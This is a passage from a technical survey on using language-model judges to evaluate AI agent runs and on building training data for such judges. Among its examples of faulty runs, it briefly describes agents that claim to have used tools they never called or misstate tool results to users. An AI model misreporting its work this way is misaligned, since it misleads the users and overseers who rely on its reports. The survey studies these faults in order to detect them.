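| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

Switching to a stronger model, with no other changes, made the two older judges pass far fewer failed runs but reject many more successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa fell. The Universal Verifier is just as strict about failed runs but rejects fewer successful ones.

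Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's gains come from its design and not from the model, which is right for kappa but not for false positives. When they ran it on GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on the same model, but its false positive rate was still 36%. The new design alone cut false positives from 45% to 36%, while the new model alone cut them from 45% to 10%. A developer who runs the design on a weak model shouldn't expect a false positive rate near zero.

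The 1% is also less certain than it looks. The published rates imply that only 59 of the 140 trajectories were failures, so one more or one fewer false pass would change the rate by nearly two percentage points. The verifier's designer had used these trajectories to measure progress during development, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

A second test used 106 trajectories from tasks on live websites. Annotators at an outside firm labelled them before and after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against the first labels, the verifier had a kappa of 0.39 and missed 62% of the successes, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.57. Against the second labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.58 and its false positive rate was 8%. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore depends on which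 labels are used.

The annotators changed about 17% of their outcome judgements after reading the verdict, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that searched for the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent had set every filter correctly, but the car it chose was not the cheapest in the results. Another agent had found the list of maps the user wanted but left it out of its answer. However, a detailed explanation can also persuade people of something false, and only one of the 34 changes went against the verifier. The verifier's real agreement with careful, independent judges is probably between the two figures.

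Every trajectory with human labels in these tests came from one small agent, Fara-7B, so this verifier may still accept more failed work from stronger agents, as other judges did in the earlier finding.

### What the redesign cost

The expert who designed the verifier needed three weeks and 32 experiments to produce about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. For a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier makes about 65 model calls, mostly to rate the screenshots. Many of these calls can run in parallel, and a smaller model can do the rating. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts would add more calls.

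Rosset and colleagues also tried to automate the design work. They gave Claude Code, a coding agent, the code and the general principles but no prompts. In about a day it produced a verifier with a kappa of around 0.55, compared with roughly 0.7 for the expert's best version. Claude Code mostly adjusted thresholds and wording in response to individual failures. The expert had noticed that the verifier was marking many runs as failures over trivial faults, and drew from this a general rule to separate minor faults from critical ones.

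When the coding agent started from the expert's finished prompts instead, it found further improvements. The most useful was to show the rubric score to the model that gives the final verdict, and to require that model to name a specific critical fault before failing a run that had earned at least 95% of the points. But when the coding agent repeated the experiment without changes, kappa was only 0.64, and it concluded that the first result had been lucky. The gain over the expert is therefore uncertain.

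The more serious problem is that the verifier misses many successes. On the WebVoyager benchmark, it passed 37.9% of Fara-7B's runs, while the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6%. If the verifier's error rates there are the same as on the 140 trajectories, it passes 68% of successes and 1% of failures. A true success rate of p would then give a pass rate of 0.68p + 0.01(1 − p), which equals 0.379 when p ≈ 0.55. On that assumption, the verifier's pass rate is about 17 percentage points too low and the benchmark judge's is about 20 points too high. Like Opus 5.5 on AgentRewardBench, the verifier is better suited to filtering training data than to measuring success rates, unless the developer corrects for its errors in this way.

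### Letting the judge inspect the environment

Sometimes rearranging the record doesn't help because it lacks the evidence, and the judge has to gather that evidence itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *AJ-Bench*, using 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. In the office, file and database tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the computer to the state the agent had left it in, so the judge could open the document, list the files or query the database before deciding. In the search tasks, the judge could look things up on the web.

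They ran two models with and without these tools. The scores are F1, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | Trajectories | GPT-5-mini: without / with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2: without / with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 / 65.9 | 63.7 / 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 / 75.7 | 62.9 / 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 / 67.5 | 60.3 / 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 100 | 65.5 / 67.3 | 66.3 / 72.7 |
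| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1 / 76.3 | 58.4 / 83.1 |
| Word | 24 | 48.4 / 72.2 | 69.8 / 78.6 |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4 / 81.9 | 70.1 / 79.7 |
| Average of the groups | 516 | 59.0 / 72.4 | 64.5 / 77.3 |

Both models improved in every group, by about 13 points on average. The gains were largest in PowerPoint, probably because a list of clicks and keystrokes shows little of what a slide looks like. They were smallest in Postgres. A judge can easily query a database, but access doesn't help it work out which rows the task should have changed.

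The final scores are still modest. A judge that passes every trajectory gets an F1 of 67 when half of them are successes. Shi and colleagues aimed for this balance in the file and database tasks, keeping up to three successes and three failures per task. GPT-5-mini's 67.3 on databases, even with tools, is therefore hardly better than the score of a judge that passes everything.

Tools also don't fully replace a strong model. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, above GPT-5-mini with tools but below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools. More reasoning didn't reliably help the judges that had tools. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Allowing the judge more turns with the environment did help, especially when the original limit was low. In the office tasks, screenshots alone worked best for Word, while Excel benefited from adding a text description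 of the screen.

This method needs an environment that can be restored. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks whose final state changed between replays, and web tasks about shopping or travel, where prices and pages change quickly. Many commercial agents perform such tasks. A developer who wants to judge real bookings would have to save the relevant records when the agent stops, because replaying the trajectory could buy a second ticket.

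### Explicit criteria and hidden facts

Prompted judges agree closely with people on several recent benchmarks. Each benchmark gives the judge detailed criteria, and two also provide facts that the trajectory doesn't reveal.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests that leave something out. In one task, the user wants to repay a friend who bought last night's concert tickets but doesn't name the friend or the amount, so the agent has to ask. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, receives the user's profile and the hidden details of the task, which include the friend's name, Theo Nguyen, and the amount, $85. It also gets a rubric with about five criteria per task, all of which the agent must meet. On 100 trajectories, the judge's verdicts matched human labels with a kappa of 0.94 for task success and 0.89 for individual criteria.

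*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) judges agents that act on photos and documents a user sends them. The judge checks five things: whether the agent did the main task, got every detail right, used its tools properly, left everything else unchanged, and read the images correctly. It receives the tool results, the images and the changes to the database, and is instructed to trust these over the agent's own account. On 100 trajectories, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge had a kappa of 0.71 with the majority of three experts, who agreed with each other at 0.78. It wrongly passed only 2 of the 56 failures but wrongly failed 12 of the 44 successes.

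*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge phone tasks from the screenshots, the actions and a rubric with eight criteria on average. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.77 on 128 trajectories. The paper also tested judging each step separately and counting a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. That version was more lenient, and kappa dropped to 0.61. Splitting up a trajectory is useful for finding evidence, but the verdict still has to be based on all the evidence together.

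| Benchmark | Trajectories | Kappa on task success | Who supplied the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | 100 | 0.94 | One annotator per trajectory |
| MM-ToolSandBox | 100 | 0.71 | Majority of three experts |
| iOSWorld | 128 | 0.77 | Four annotators, each with a share |

These figures show that a general model can apply a clear rubric much as a person does. They don't test whether the rubric captures what users want, because the people applied the same criteria as the judge. The iPrefBench result also can't be compared with how often people agree with each other, because each trajectory was labelled only once.

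People had also checked the criteria for each task in advance. In iPrefBench, eight reviewers revised the candidate tasks and their rubrics, and two more people then carried out the tasks. Jang and colleagues' annotators performed every task by hand, and 44 of the 175 candidates needed corrections. This is practical for a fixed benchmark, but not for an agent whose users keep making new requests. The Universal Verifier writes its own rubric for each request, which may partly explain its lower agreement.

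High agreement may not carry over to another agent either. Jang and colleagues' 128 trajectories all came from Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's kappa was 0.49 on 32 trajectories from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on 32 from GPT-5.4 Mini. The size of the drop is uncertain because the samples are small and the annotators hadn't calibrated their labels as they had for the first set. The judge made no errors on the 27 criteria about tapping or selecting, but erred on 15% of those about whether the agent had reported the right information.

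It is hard to predict which model will judge best. With the same rubric and trajectories, the full-size GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.51, lower than GPT-5.4 Mini's. It rejected 27 runs that people had passed and passed only one that they had failed. GPT-5.4 was also the weakest of four judges in Ma and colleagues' comparison, where it missed 41% of successes. An open-weight Qwen model had the highest kappa of the four, at 0.74. It missed only 7% of successes but passed 18% of failures, and it was more lenient towards agents from its own model family. Trying several general models on the same labelled trajectories takes an afternoon and could make training unnecessary.

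### Replacing the judge with code

If the facts that determine the verdict are in a database, a program can often check them without a judge, as in *τ-bench*. The program takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time, and isn't affected by an agent's confident summary.

Ma and colleagues ran such a check alongside their judge. For every task, they specified which records the agent should create, change or delete. A program compares the actual changes with the expected ones. It requires identifiers and numbers to match exactly, gives partial credit for similar text, and returns zero if the agent changed a part of the database that should have stayed the same.

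Among runs whose final state was nearly correct, scoring at least 0.8 out of 1 on this check, the judge still failed 48% of those by Claude 4.5 Opus and 52% of those by GPT-5.4. It usually failed them for a missed instruction, a fact misread from an image, or an extra change. Some of these rejections must be mistakes, given how many successes the judge misses. But the two measures also rank the agents differently. GPT-5.4 came closer to the expected state on average, 0.865 against 0.848, while Opus completed more tasks according to the judge, 48.8% against 41.5%. Partial credit is a poor substitute for a verdict on tasks where a small error can have serious consequences, such as a wrong digit that sends money to the wrong person.

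A stricter program can reject a correct answer, as it did when an agent named the right national park in a full sentence. For the office tasks, Shi and colleagues started with scripts that compare the agent's file with a reference file, but inspected each trajectory by hand before accepting its label. Writing the expected states also takes work. Of the 300 tasks that reached Ma and colleagues' final review, about 50 needed corrections and 42 had to be removed.

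Often the best solution is to divide the work between a program and a judge. In the flight example, a program can add the fare and the insurance, compare the total with $250, check that the flight leaves after noon, and flag any item in the booking that isn't a flight. The judge, given the correct total, would then only need to decide whether the agent told the user the truth about the price, which is much easier than deciding whether the whole run succeeded.

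Code may be able to replace the judge completely in training environments, where the developer writes the tasks, but not for real users' requests.

### Is training still worth it?

These results are the main argument against training a specialised judge. With clear criteria and the right evidence, general models reached kappas of about 0.6 to 0.9 without learning from any labelled trajectories. Much of the apparent weakness of general-purpose judges may come from their prompts and inputs.

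However, none of these studies compared its redesigned judge with a trained one on the same trajectories. They show that a judge can be good without special training, but they don't rule out that training would improve it. A trained judge could use the same rubrics, selected screenshots and database records. A developer might still want a trained judge for three reasons.

Cost is the most obvious reason to train a judge. A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 tasks, 8 attempts at each and 10 passes through the set produces 80,000 trajectories. At 65 calls per trajectory, the Universal Verifier would make 5.2 million calls. A small trained judge that needs one call could be far cheaper, if it is accurate enough. But some prompted judges are also inexpensive. Jang and colleagues used a small commercial model that read each trajectory in one call, so a fair comparison would start with a judge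 like theirs.

Another reason is privacy, since trajectories can contain messages, bank records and medical details that many companies can't send to an outside provider. These companies need a model they can run themselves, but it doesn't have to be specially trained. The Qwen model that did well in Ma and colleagues' comparison has downloadable weights, but it has 397 billion parameters. A company without the hardware for that would need a smaller model, which is more likely to need training.

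Training a judge is most justified when a general model still gets a judgement wrong despite having the evidence and the criteria. The feasibility question in OSWorld-Pro comes close to this, because GPT-5.6 did much worse than a second person even with the whole trajectory and an explicit question. People can answer the question consistently, so a model could learn from their labels. Before collecting thousands of labels, a developer should try showing the judge only the few screenshots relevant to each subgoal. If the judge then answers correctly, giving it better access to the evidence is enough, and it doesn't need more training.

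## Collecting trajectories and building training pairs

A judge learns whatever distinguishes the better trajectories in its training data from the worse ones. If the better ones are usually shorter, or usually come from the same agent, the judge can learn to recognise that instead of checking the work. The two trajectories in a training pair should therefore differ in how well the agent did the task, and in as little else as possible.

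Wang and colleagues suggest using their method for building Plan-RewardBench to create training data too. It is the most useful pipeline to follow here because it produces pairs of whole trajectories, whereas the ToolPref-Pairwise-30K pipeline produces pairs of single responses and the ToolPRMBench pipeline produces pairs of single steps.

### Tasks and tool environments

Collecting trajectories requires a set of tasks, each with tools that an agent can call. Wang and colleagues take theirs from Toucan, a public collection of agent runs with realistic tool descriptions and recorded tool outputs. To add new tools, a developer needs a description of each one, plus software that runs the calls and records the results. A new kind of task also needs its own rubric and a list of typical failures.

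When collecting trajectories, the developer should decide what evidence the judge will receive once deployed, and save the same evidence for every training trajectory. For example, if the judge will check the final database record, that record has to be in the training data, and should be saved now because it may be impossible to recover later.

A faulty environment produces misleading labels. If the button that confirms a booking does nothing, every agent fails, and a judge trained on the outcomes learns to mark down agents that did everything right. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports a manual audit of 80 synthetic web environments that found 1,286 defects, about 16 per environment. The paper's automatic checker found between 84% and 93% of the defects, depending on their type, so removing only the defects it finds would leave some in place.

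Pages on live websites change, and nobody can look up the correct final state of a task. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a family of agents that operate computers, uses a synthetic environment whenever a task allows it. One reason is that its judge for tasks that change such an environment makes fewer labelling errors than the Universal Verifier.

Task difficulty also matters because an outcome-based pair needs one success and one failure. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include at least one of each is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, that is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1, and 15% when p is 0.02. Very hard tasks therefore yield few pairs per rollout.

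### Rollouts from several policies

Wang and colleagues collected several rollouts for each task, using six models (including Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2) and two programs for running agents. They also varied the system prompts and the randomness of the models' output. They dropped rollouts that crashed or contained malformed tool calls, and recorded each remaining rollout's length, number of turns and share of tool text.

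Collecting trajectories from several agents helps because each agent has habits that a judge can mistake for quality. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found an example in τ-bench, whose rules forbid agents to call a tool and reply to the user in the same turn. The benchmark's own check ignores violations of this rule, but strict judges count them as failures. Agents broke the rule at different rates, so the judges' error rates also differed between agents. Correcting one agent's results with error rates measured on another gave worse estimates than no correction in all 16 comparisons. If most of the good trajectories in a training set come from an agent with a particular habit, the judge may learn to reward that habit.

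Each model should therefore supply both better and worse trajectories. For their file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues took the trajectories for each task from different model families and converted them all to the same format, to make it harder to tell from style which model had produced a trajectory.

Some of the agents also need to be strong. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), judges did better on longer trajectories, largely because the agent in a long run had usually wandered off the task and failed in an obvious way. In the same paper, judges weaker than the agent were more likely to approve its work. A training set full of obvious failures by weak agents would do little to prepare a judge for strong agents.

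The most direct evidence for mixing agents in training data comes from software repair. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on single trajectories, labelled by running each project's tests. It compared training data from the agent under evaluation, from Claude Sonnet 4, and from both. It tested each judge on 32 attempts at each of 500 bugs by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. "Best of 32" is the share of bugs the agent fixed when the judge chose one attempt per bug.

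| Source of training data | Agent under evaluation | AUROC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent | Flash | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Flash | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Both | Flash | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| The same agent | Max | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Max | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Both | Max | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

The mixture did best overall, with the best AUROC for both agents and by far the best calibration for Flash. For Max, training on its own trajectories gave a slightly lower calibration error and a slightly better selection result, but the selection difference of 0.8 percentage points is only four bugs. Judges trained only on Claude's trajectories ranked the Qwen agents' attempts almost as well as judges trained on those agents' own trajectories. This is some evidence that a judge can transfer to an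 agent it wasn't trained on, at least among strong coding agents.

### Hard negatives

A judge learns little from comparing a good trajectory with an obviously bad one. About 70% of the trajectories in Plan-RewardBench are natural rollouts, which include the agents' own mistakes. A language model made small edits to another 22%, and a program inserted faults by rule into the other 8%.

| Kind of task | Faults inserted by rule | Most common faults in the worse trajectories |
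|---|---|---|
| Planning | Dropped or swapped constraint, broken dependency between steps, wrong sum, similar item in place of the right one | Redundant calls, partly finished work |
| Unhelpful tools | Needless tool call, false claim about abilities or results | Claiming to have used a tool without calling it |
| Error recovery | Unchanged retry, early surrender, wrong diagnosis | Unchanged retry |
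| Refusals | Late refusal, compliance, refusal that only cites missing tools | Compliance |

For the model edits, Wang and colleagues start from the highest-scoring trajectories. The editing model has to introduce one fault by changing only the agent's text, while preserving its style and every tool call and output. They discard an edit if it alters the user's request, contradicts the tool output in a way they didn't intend, or changes the length or formatting enough to reveal which trajectory was edited. Because the tool calls stay the same, this method can't produce examples of an agent calling the wrong tool. Those have to come from the rollouts or the rules.

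The benchmark's four groups are deliberately unequal in size. It has only 51 refusal pairs because good hard negatives for refusals are rare, and forcing the number up was expected to add weak or artificial-looking examples.

A developer can make a hard negative by pairing an existing trajectory with a different request. *AgentHorizon* pairs trajectories with both matched and swapped instructions. For example, a run that correctly books an afternoon flight becomes a failure if the request is changed to a morning one. Nothing in the agent's behaviour looks wrong, so the judge has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted.

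Natural trajectories that closely resemble each other are scarce. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) searched 66,000 coding trajectories for pairs to use in a related training task, where a model picks the trajectory that supports a given code fix. Both trajectories in a pair come from the same version of the same project and concern the same function. The paper masked the text of the fixes so that a model couldn't simply match them to the answer, and GPT-5.4 rejected pairs with other obvious clues. Only about 1,000 pairs remained. When strict filtering leaves so few pairs, editing good runs is an attractive way to produce more.

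### One pair worked by hand

Suppose the airline's agent had handled the earlier booking well. The user wants a flight from Chicago to Denver on 3 June, after noon and for less than $250. The agent books the 1 p.m. flight without extras and reports the result accurately. An editor then makes the worse trajectory by changing one number in the last message.

| Part of the record | Better trajectory | Worse trajectory |
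|---|---|---|
| Booking call | 1 p.m. flight, no extras | The same |
| Tool output | Total $215, free cancellation for 24 hours | The same |
| Agent's last message | The 1 p.m. flight costs $215, and you can cancel free of charge for 24 hours | The 1 p.m. flight costs $215, and you can cancel free of charge for 48 hours |

To choose correctly, the judge has to find the cancellation period in the tool output and compare it with each message. The price, departure time and reservation are right in both, so a judge that only checks whether the user got a suitable flight would call this a tie. The false statement matters because a user who relies on it and cancels after 30 hours could lose the fare.

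If the agent also mentioned 24 hours when it first offered the flight, the edited version would contradict itself, and a judge could spot the fault without reading the tool output. Editing an earlier message can cause a similar problem, because later messages respond to the original wording. The safest edit changes a fact that the agent states only once, in the last message.

The edits should also vary across the whole set of pairs. If every edit doubles a number, the judge can learn to distrust the larger one, so other pairs should have a tool output of 48 hours and a false message of 24. The editing model may also leave traces of its style. A developer can guard against this by asking the same model to reword the better trajectory lightly without changing any facts, so that it has edited both versions.

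### Choosing which trajectories to pair

Language models score every candidate trajectory from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues then pair a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one for the same task. The benchmark includes both near-miss pairs, whose scores differ by one point, and clear pairs, whose scores differ by two or more. Another model pass compares the two trajectories in each pair directly, and Wang and colleagues keep the pair only if this comparison agrees with the scores.

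A near miss can be only slightly worse than the better trajectory. In one example described earlier, the worse agent added up three numbers a second time, and in another it repeated a failed request for an image. It still earned 4 out of 5 in both.

The size of the gap reflects how serious a fault is, not how hard it is to notice. In the cancellation example, the agent contradicts the tool output, so the planning rubric would give it 1 out of 5. The pair would count as clear even though the two records differ by a single number. A redundant tool call lowers the score by only one point but is visible in the list of actions. A developer who wants pairs that are hard to judge should therefore also measure how often an ordinary judge gets them wrong.

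### Checking for giveaways

Length is the most obvious clue that a trajectory failed, because failing agents often keep trying until they run out of steps. Rosset and colleagues found that 707 of the AgentRewardBench trajectories went over the step budget, and that human annotators had marked 94% of those as failures. A judge that learned only to fail such runs would agree with the annotators on 94% of them without understanding any of the tasks. To counter this in their office tasks, Shi and colleagues selected successes with many steps and failures with few.

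Wang and colleagues balance length and the share of tool text when they select pairs. In six of their seven groups, the better and worse trajectories have average lengths within about 5% of each other. In the seventh group, refusals, the better trajectories average 1,219 tokens and the worse 2,233. These figures include the tool descriptions, which are identical within a pair. Without them, the worse trajectories are about 2.7 times as long as the better ones, probably because an agent that complies writes more than one that declines. A judge trained on these pairs could learn that a short answer to a dangerous request is a safe one. The training set should therefore include long, helpful refusals and short acts of compliance.

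It is better to count how often the shorter trajectory wins than to compare average lengths. The better trajectory could be slightly shorter in 80 pairs out of 100 and much longer in the other 20, which would make the averages equal but still reward a judge for picking the shorter one.

The agent's own commentary is harder to deal with. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that trained judges of coding agents relied heavily on the agent's stated thoughts and less on the code it submitted. Agents that sound confident are often right, so training rewards the judge for trusting their tone. Including confident failures and hesitant successes in the training data would make that shortcut less useful. A developer could also remove the agent's thoughts from some of the examples.

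Before training a judge, a developer can fit a simple classifier to the pairs using only features such as the difference in length, the number of turns and the name of the agent model. On held-out tasks, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% would already suggest that these features help predict which trajectory is labelled better. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) runs similar checks on datasets that mark the step where a run went wrong, testing rules that use only a step's position and classifiers that are given one step without the rest of the run.

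Another check is to hide the evidence that a correct choice requires. In the cancellation pair, a judge that can't see the tool output should do no better than chance. *AgentHorizon* ran a similar check on its swapped instructions. When Qwen 3.6 27B received the trajectories without any instruction, it passed 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped ones, so that judge found nothing in the trajectories themselves to tell the two apart.

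Discarding pairs to correct a length imbalance can remove much of the data. If the shorter trajectory wins 700 of 1,000 pairs, getting an even split means discarding 400 of those 700 at random, or 40% of the data. The developer can instead collect more long, successful trajectories and keep all the existing pairs.

Every version of a task has to go in the same set, either training or test. *ReCast* (2026) describes AFTraj-2K, a dataset of 2,276 trajectories from teams of agents, which keeps each successful trajectory in the same set as the faulty versions made from it.

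### Pairs of responses and pairs of steps

Whole trajectories are expensive to produce and compare, and the two other pipelines avoid much of that cost by cutting trajectories into smaller pieces.

| | Plan-RewardBench | ToolPref-Pairwise-30K | ToolPRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair compares | Two whole trajectories | Two responses to one history | Two next actions after one history |
| Number of pairs | 1,171 | 30,000 | 984 |
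| Source of the worse one | Rollouts, model edits, rule-based faults | Responses from five models | Sampled actions, or the first error in a failed run |
| Basis for the preference | Rubric scores from language models | Similarity to a reference response | Reference solution, with checks by language models |

ToolPref-Pairwise-30K is the training set for ToolRM. Li and colleagues built it from seven public tool-calling datasets with about 85,000 tasks in all. They cut each conversation after every assistant message, which gave 118,750 pieces, each with a history and a reference response. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, then wrote their own responses to each history.

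A program scores these responses by comparing their tool calls with those in the reference. A response gets 0 if it makes a different number of calls from the reference or makes two identical calls. Otherwise, the program finds the best match for each reference call among the response's calls to the same tool. The similarity of two calls is the number of arguments with identical names and values, divided by the number of different argument names across both. The response's score is the average similarity over the reference calls.

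For example, the reference call might search for flights with four arguments: Chicago, Denver, 3 June and a maximum price of $250. A response that gets the date wrong has three of the four arguments right and scores 0.75. If it also omits the price, it scores 0.5. A response with the correct search and an extra, harmless one scores 0, the same as a response that calls the wrong tool.

The program takes little compute and scores consistently, but it can't assess what the agent tells the user. A response automatically scores 1 if neither it nor the reference contains a tool call, so the agent that reported $215 when the tool had returned $255 would get full marks for that message. The program also penalises any valid approach that differs from the reference.

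Li and colleagues next discard every history for which all five responses matched the reference, because there is nothing to compare, and every history for which none did, because the history or the reference is probably faulty. They pair responses whose scores differ, then select 30,000 pairs, spread as evenly as possible across source datasets and sizes of score gap. Without this balancing, half of the data would come from one dataset, APIGen. Within each combination of source and gap, they take the pairs with the most tool calls and arguments first.

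A judge trained on 30,000 randomly chosen pairs did 4.6 percentage points worse than one trained on the selected pairs. Results peaked at 30,000 pairs and fell at 40,000. The selection adds the hardest pairs first, so a larger set is also easier on average, and the drop doesn't show that more data is harmful.

ToolPRMBench works with single steps and collects errors in two ways. One is offline sampling, which gives a model the correct history up to some step and asks it for the next action. If that action differs from the reference action in a way that matters, the two form a pair. The agent never carries out the wrong action, so the history stays correct and each pair isolates a single error.

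Online sampling runs the agent through the whole task and keeps the runs that fail. A language model then compares each failed run with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and proposes a better action. These histories contain the agent's own detours and are more realistic, but the quality of each training pair depends on whether the model correctly identifies the first wrong step.

A step error can be subtle. In one example, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The worse action gives the copy command full file paths, which looks reasonable, but this tool accepts only names in the current folder. The better action changes folder first. A judge has to read the tool's description to see the difference.

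A judge cannot learn to assess a whole trajectory from either dataset, but both could still be useful as a first stage, before training on a smaller number of whole-trajectory pairs.

### What artificial errors teach and miss

A developer who inserts an error into an existing trajectory knows what is wrong and where, can produce rare faults on demand, and needs only an edit instead of a new rollout. Pairs of original and edited trajectories work well for teaching a judge to compare an agent's statements with the tool output, because the two versions often differ only in whether the statements match the output.

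Judges learn less from them about real failures, in which one mistake leads to others. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) produces runs that are closer to real failures. It restarts the agent at a random step with instructions to make a particular kind of error, then lets it continue, so the later steps follow from the mistake. It keeps only the runs that fail. Placing errors at random is still unrealistic, because the decisive errors in Who&When, a set of 184 failures with human annotations, tend to come early.

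*CORRECT* (2025) copies real mistakes instead. It matches each successful run with the most similar failure that people have annotated, and has GPT-5 adapt that failure to the new task. This should give more plausible errors, but only of the kinds that people have already annotated.

Checking whether artificial failures resemble real ones is difficult. *Aegis* (2025) contains 9,533 trajectories with 14 kinds of inserted error. It converts each trajectory into a list of numbers that represents its general meaning, and finds that the artificial set is about as far from a real benchmark as two real benchmarks are from each other. This is only weak evidence that the failures are realistic, because the distance mostly reflects the topic and wording of the trajectories, and one implausible step would hardly change it.

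Training on realistic errors may also fail to teach the intended skill. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted mistakes into worked multiplication problems. These covered nearly all the errors the model made on its own, yet training on them didn't teach it to correct its own work. Judging another agent is a different skill, so this result may not apply to judges.

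The closest test on judges gave mixed results. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li and colleagues inserted wrong actions into correct trajectories and trained step judges on the resulting pairs. They report relative gains of more than 22% on GTA, one of their four source benchmarks. On another, ToolTalk, one judge got slightly worse and the other barely improved. The baseline for the GTA gain is unclear, because one of the judges scores 84.7% on GTA in the main results, and a 22% relative gain from there would exceed 100%.

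These results favour using artificial errors as a supplement, as Plan-RewardBench does. But nobody has trained judges on different proportions, so its mix of 70%, 22% and 8% is untested. The test set, at least, should consist of natural runs. *ARE* (2025), which presents a platform for building agent environments, first tested its judge on altered versions of correct trajectories. Because those might not resemble what agents really do, it then tested the judge on 450 real runs with human labels.

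### How much data, and in what proportions

Shum and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on training sets of 500 to 100,000 labelled trajectories. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could make best-of-N selection worse as N grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved it as N grew. The gains flattened at around 25,000 trajectories.

More attempts can hurt because a single mistakenly high score is enough to select a failed attempt. Suppose a judge gives a very high score to 2% of failures, and half of the agent's attempts fail. The chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, among 4 attempts and 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, among 32. Shum and colleagues think that judges with little training make these errors on trajectories unlike those in their training data, which are more likely to appear as the number of attempts grows.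 Two earlier judges of coding agents were trained on only 2,636 and 3,321 trajectories, well within the range where these errors can occur.

Calibration kept improving with more data. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000. A developer who only wants to pick the best of a few attempts may therefore need less data than one who wants to use the scores as probabilities.

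These figures are for single labelled trajectories from coding agents, not pairs, so 25,000 isn't a target for every project. A developer can find the right amount for their own agent by training on, say, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples and checking whether results on held-out tasks are still improving.

Shum and colleagues also kept the total fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. Each cell gives the result for Flash, then Max.

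| Successes to failures | AUROC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 / 0.755 | 0.080 / 0.121 | 62.0% / 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 / 0.734 | 0.132 / 0.157 | 60.8% / 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 / 0.736 | 0.235 / 0.371 | 61.0% / 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 / 0.742 | 0.185 / 0.299 | 61.6% / 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 / 0.738 | 0.349 / 0.541 | 60.2% / 70.6% |

The 2:1 ratio did best in five of the six columns. The exception is selection for Max, where 1:4 did better by 0.8 percentage points, or four bugs. They didn't test ratios above 2:1 because they had too few successes, so the best ratio could be higher.

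The differences are small in AUROC and selection but large in calibration. One likely reason is that a judge trained mostly on failures underestimates how often the agent succeeds. Max fixes 67.0% of the bugs at its first attempt, almost exactly two successes for every failure. That can't fully explain the result, since Flash succeeds about half the time and its scores were still better calibrated at 2:1 than at 1:1. But the match between Max's success rate and the 2:1 ratio suggests that the best ratio depends on how often the agent succeeds, so 2:1 is worth testing before using it with a weak agent.

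A developer can sometimes correct a judge's scores for a different success rate without retraining the judge. Suppose the judge was well calibrated on data with one success for every eight failures, and the agent now succeeds twice as often as it fails. The odds of success have risen from 1/8 to 2, so the developer multiplies the odds implied by each score by 16. A score of 0.2 means odds of 0.25, which become 4, or a probability of 0.8. The correction assumes that successes and failures look the same as before and only their frequency has changed.

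Adding more sources of tasks helped less than adding agents. SWE-rebench alone, one of the collections of software bugs, gave an AUROC of 0.814 for Flash and 0.774 for Max. Adding two other collections lowered these to 0.807 and 0.766. The calibration error fell slightly, but one combination of two collections gave worse calibration than either alone. Task variety may matter more for a judge that has to work on new kinds of task, which this experiment didn't test.

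The combination of these choices matters more than any one of them. Shum and colleagues trained two judges on 20,000 trajectories each. The first judge's set had a 2:1 ratio and a mix of agents and sources, while the second's had a 1:4 ratio and a single source, with trajectories only from other agents. The judges improved best-of-N selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, so a developer who compared them only on selection would have missed that the first had an AUROC 0.095 higher and a third of the calibration error.

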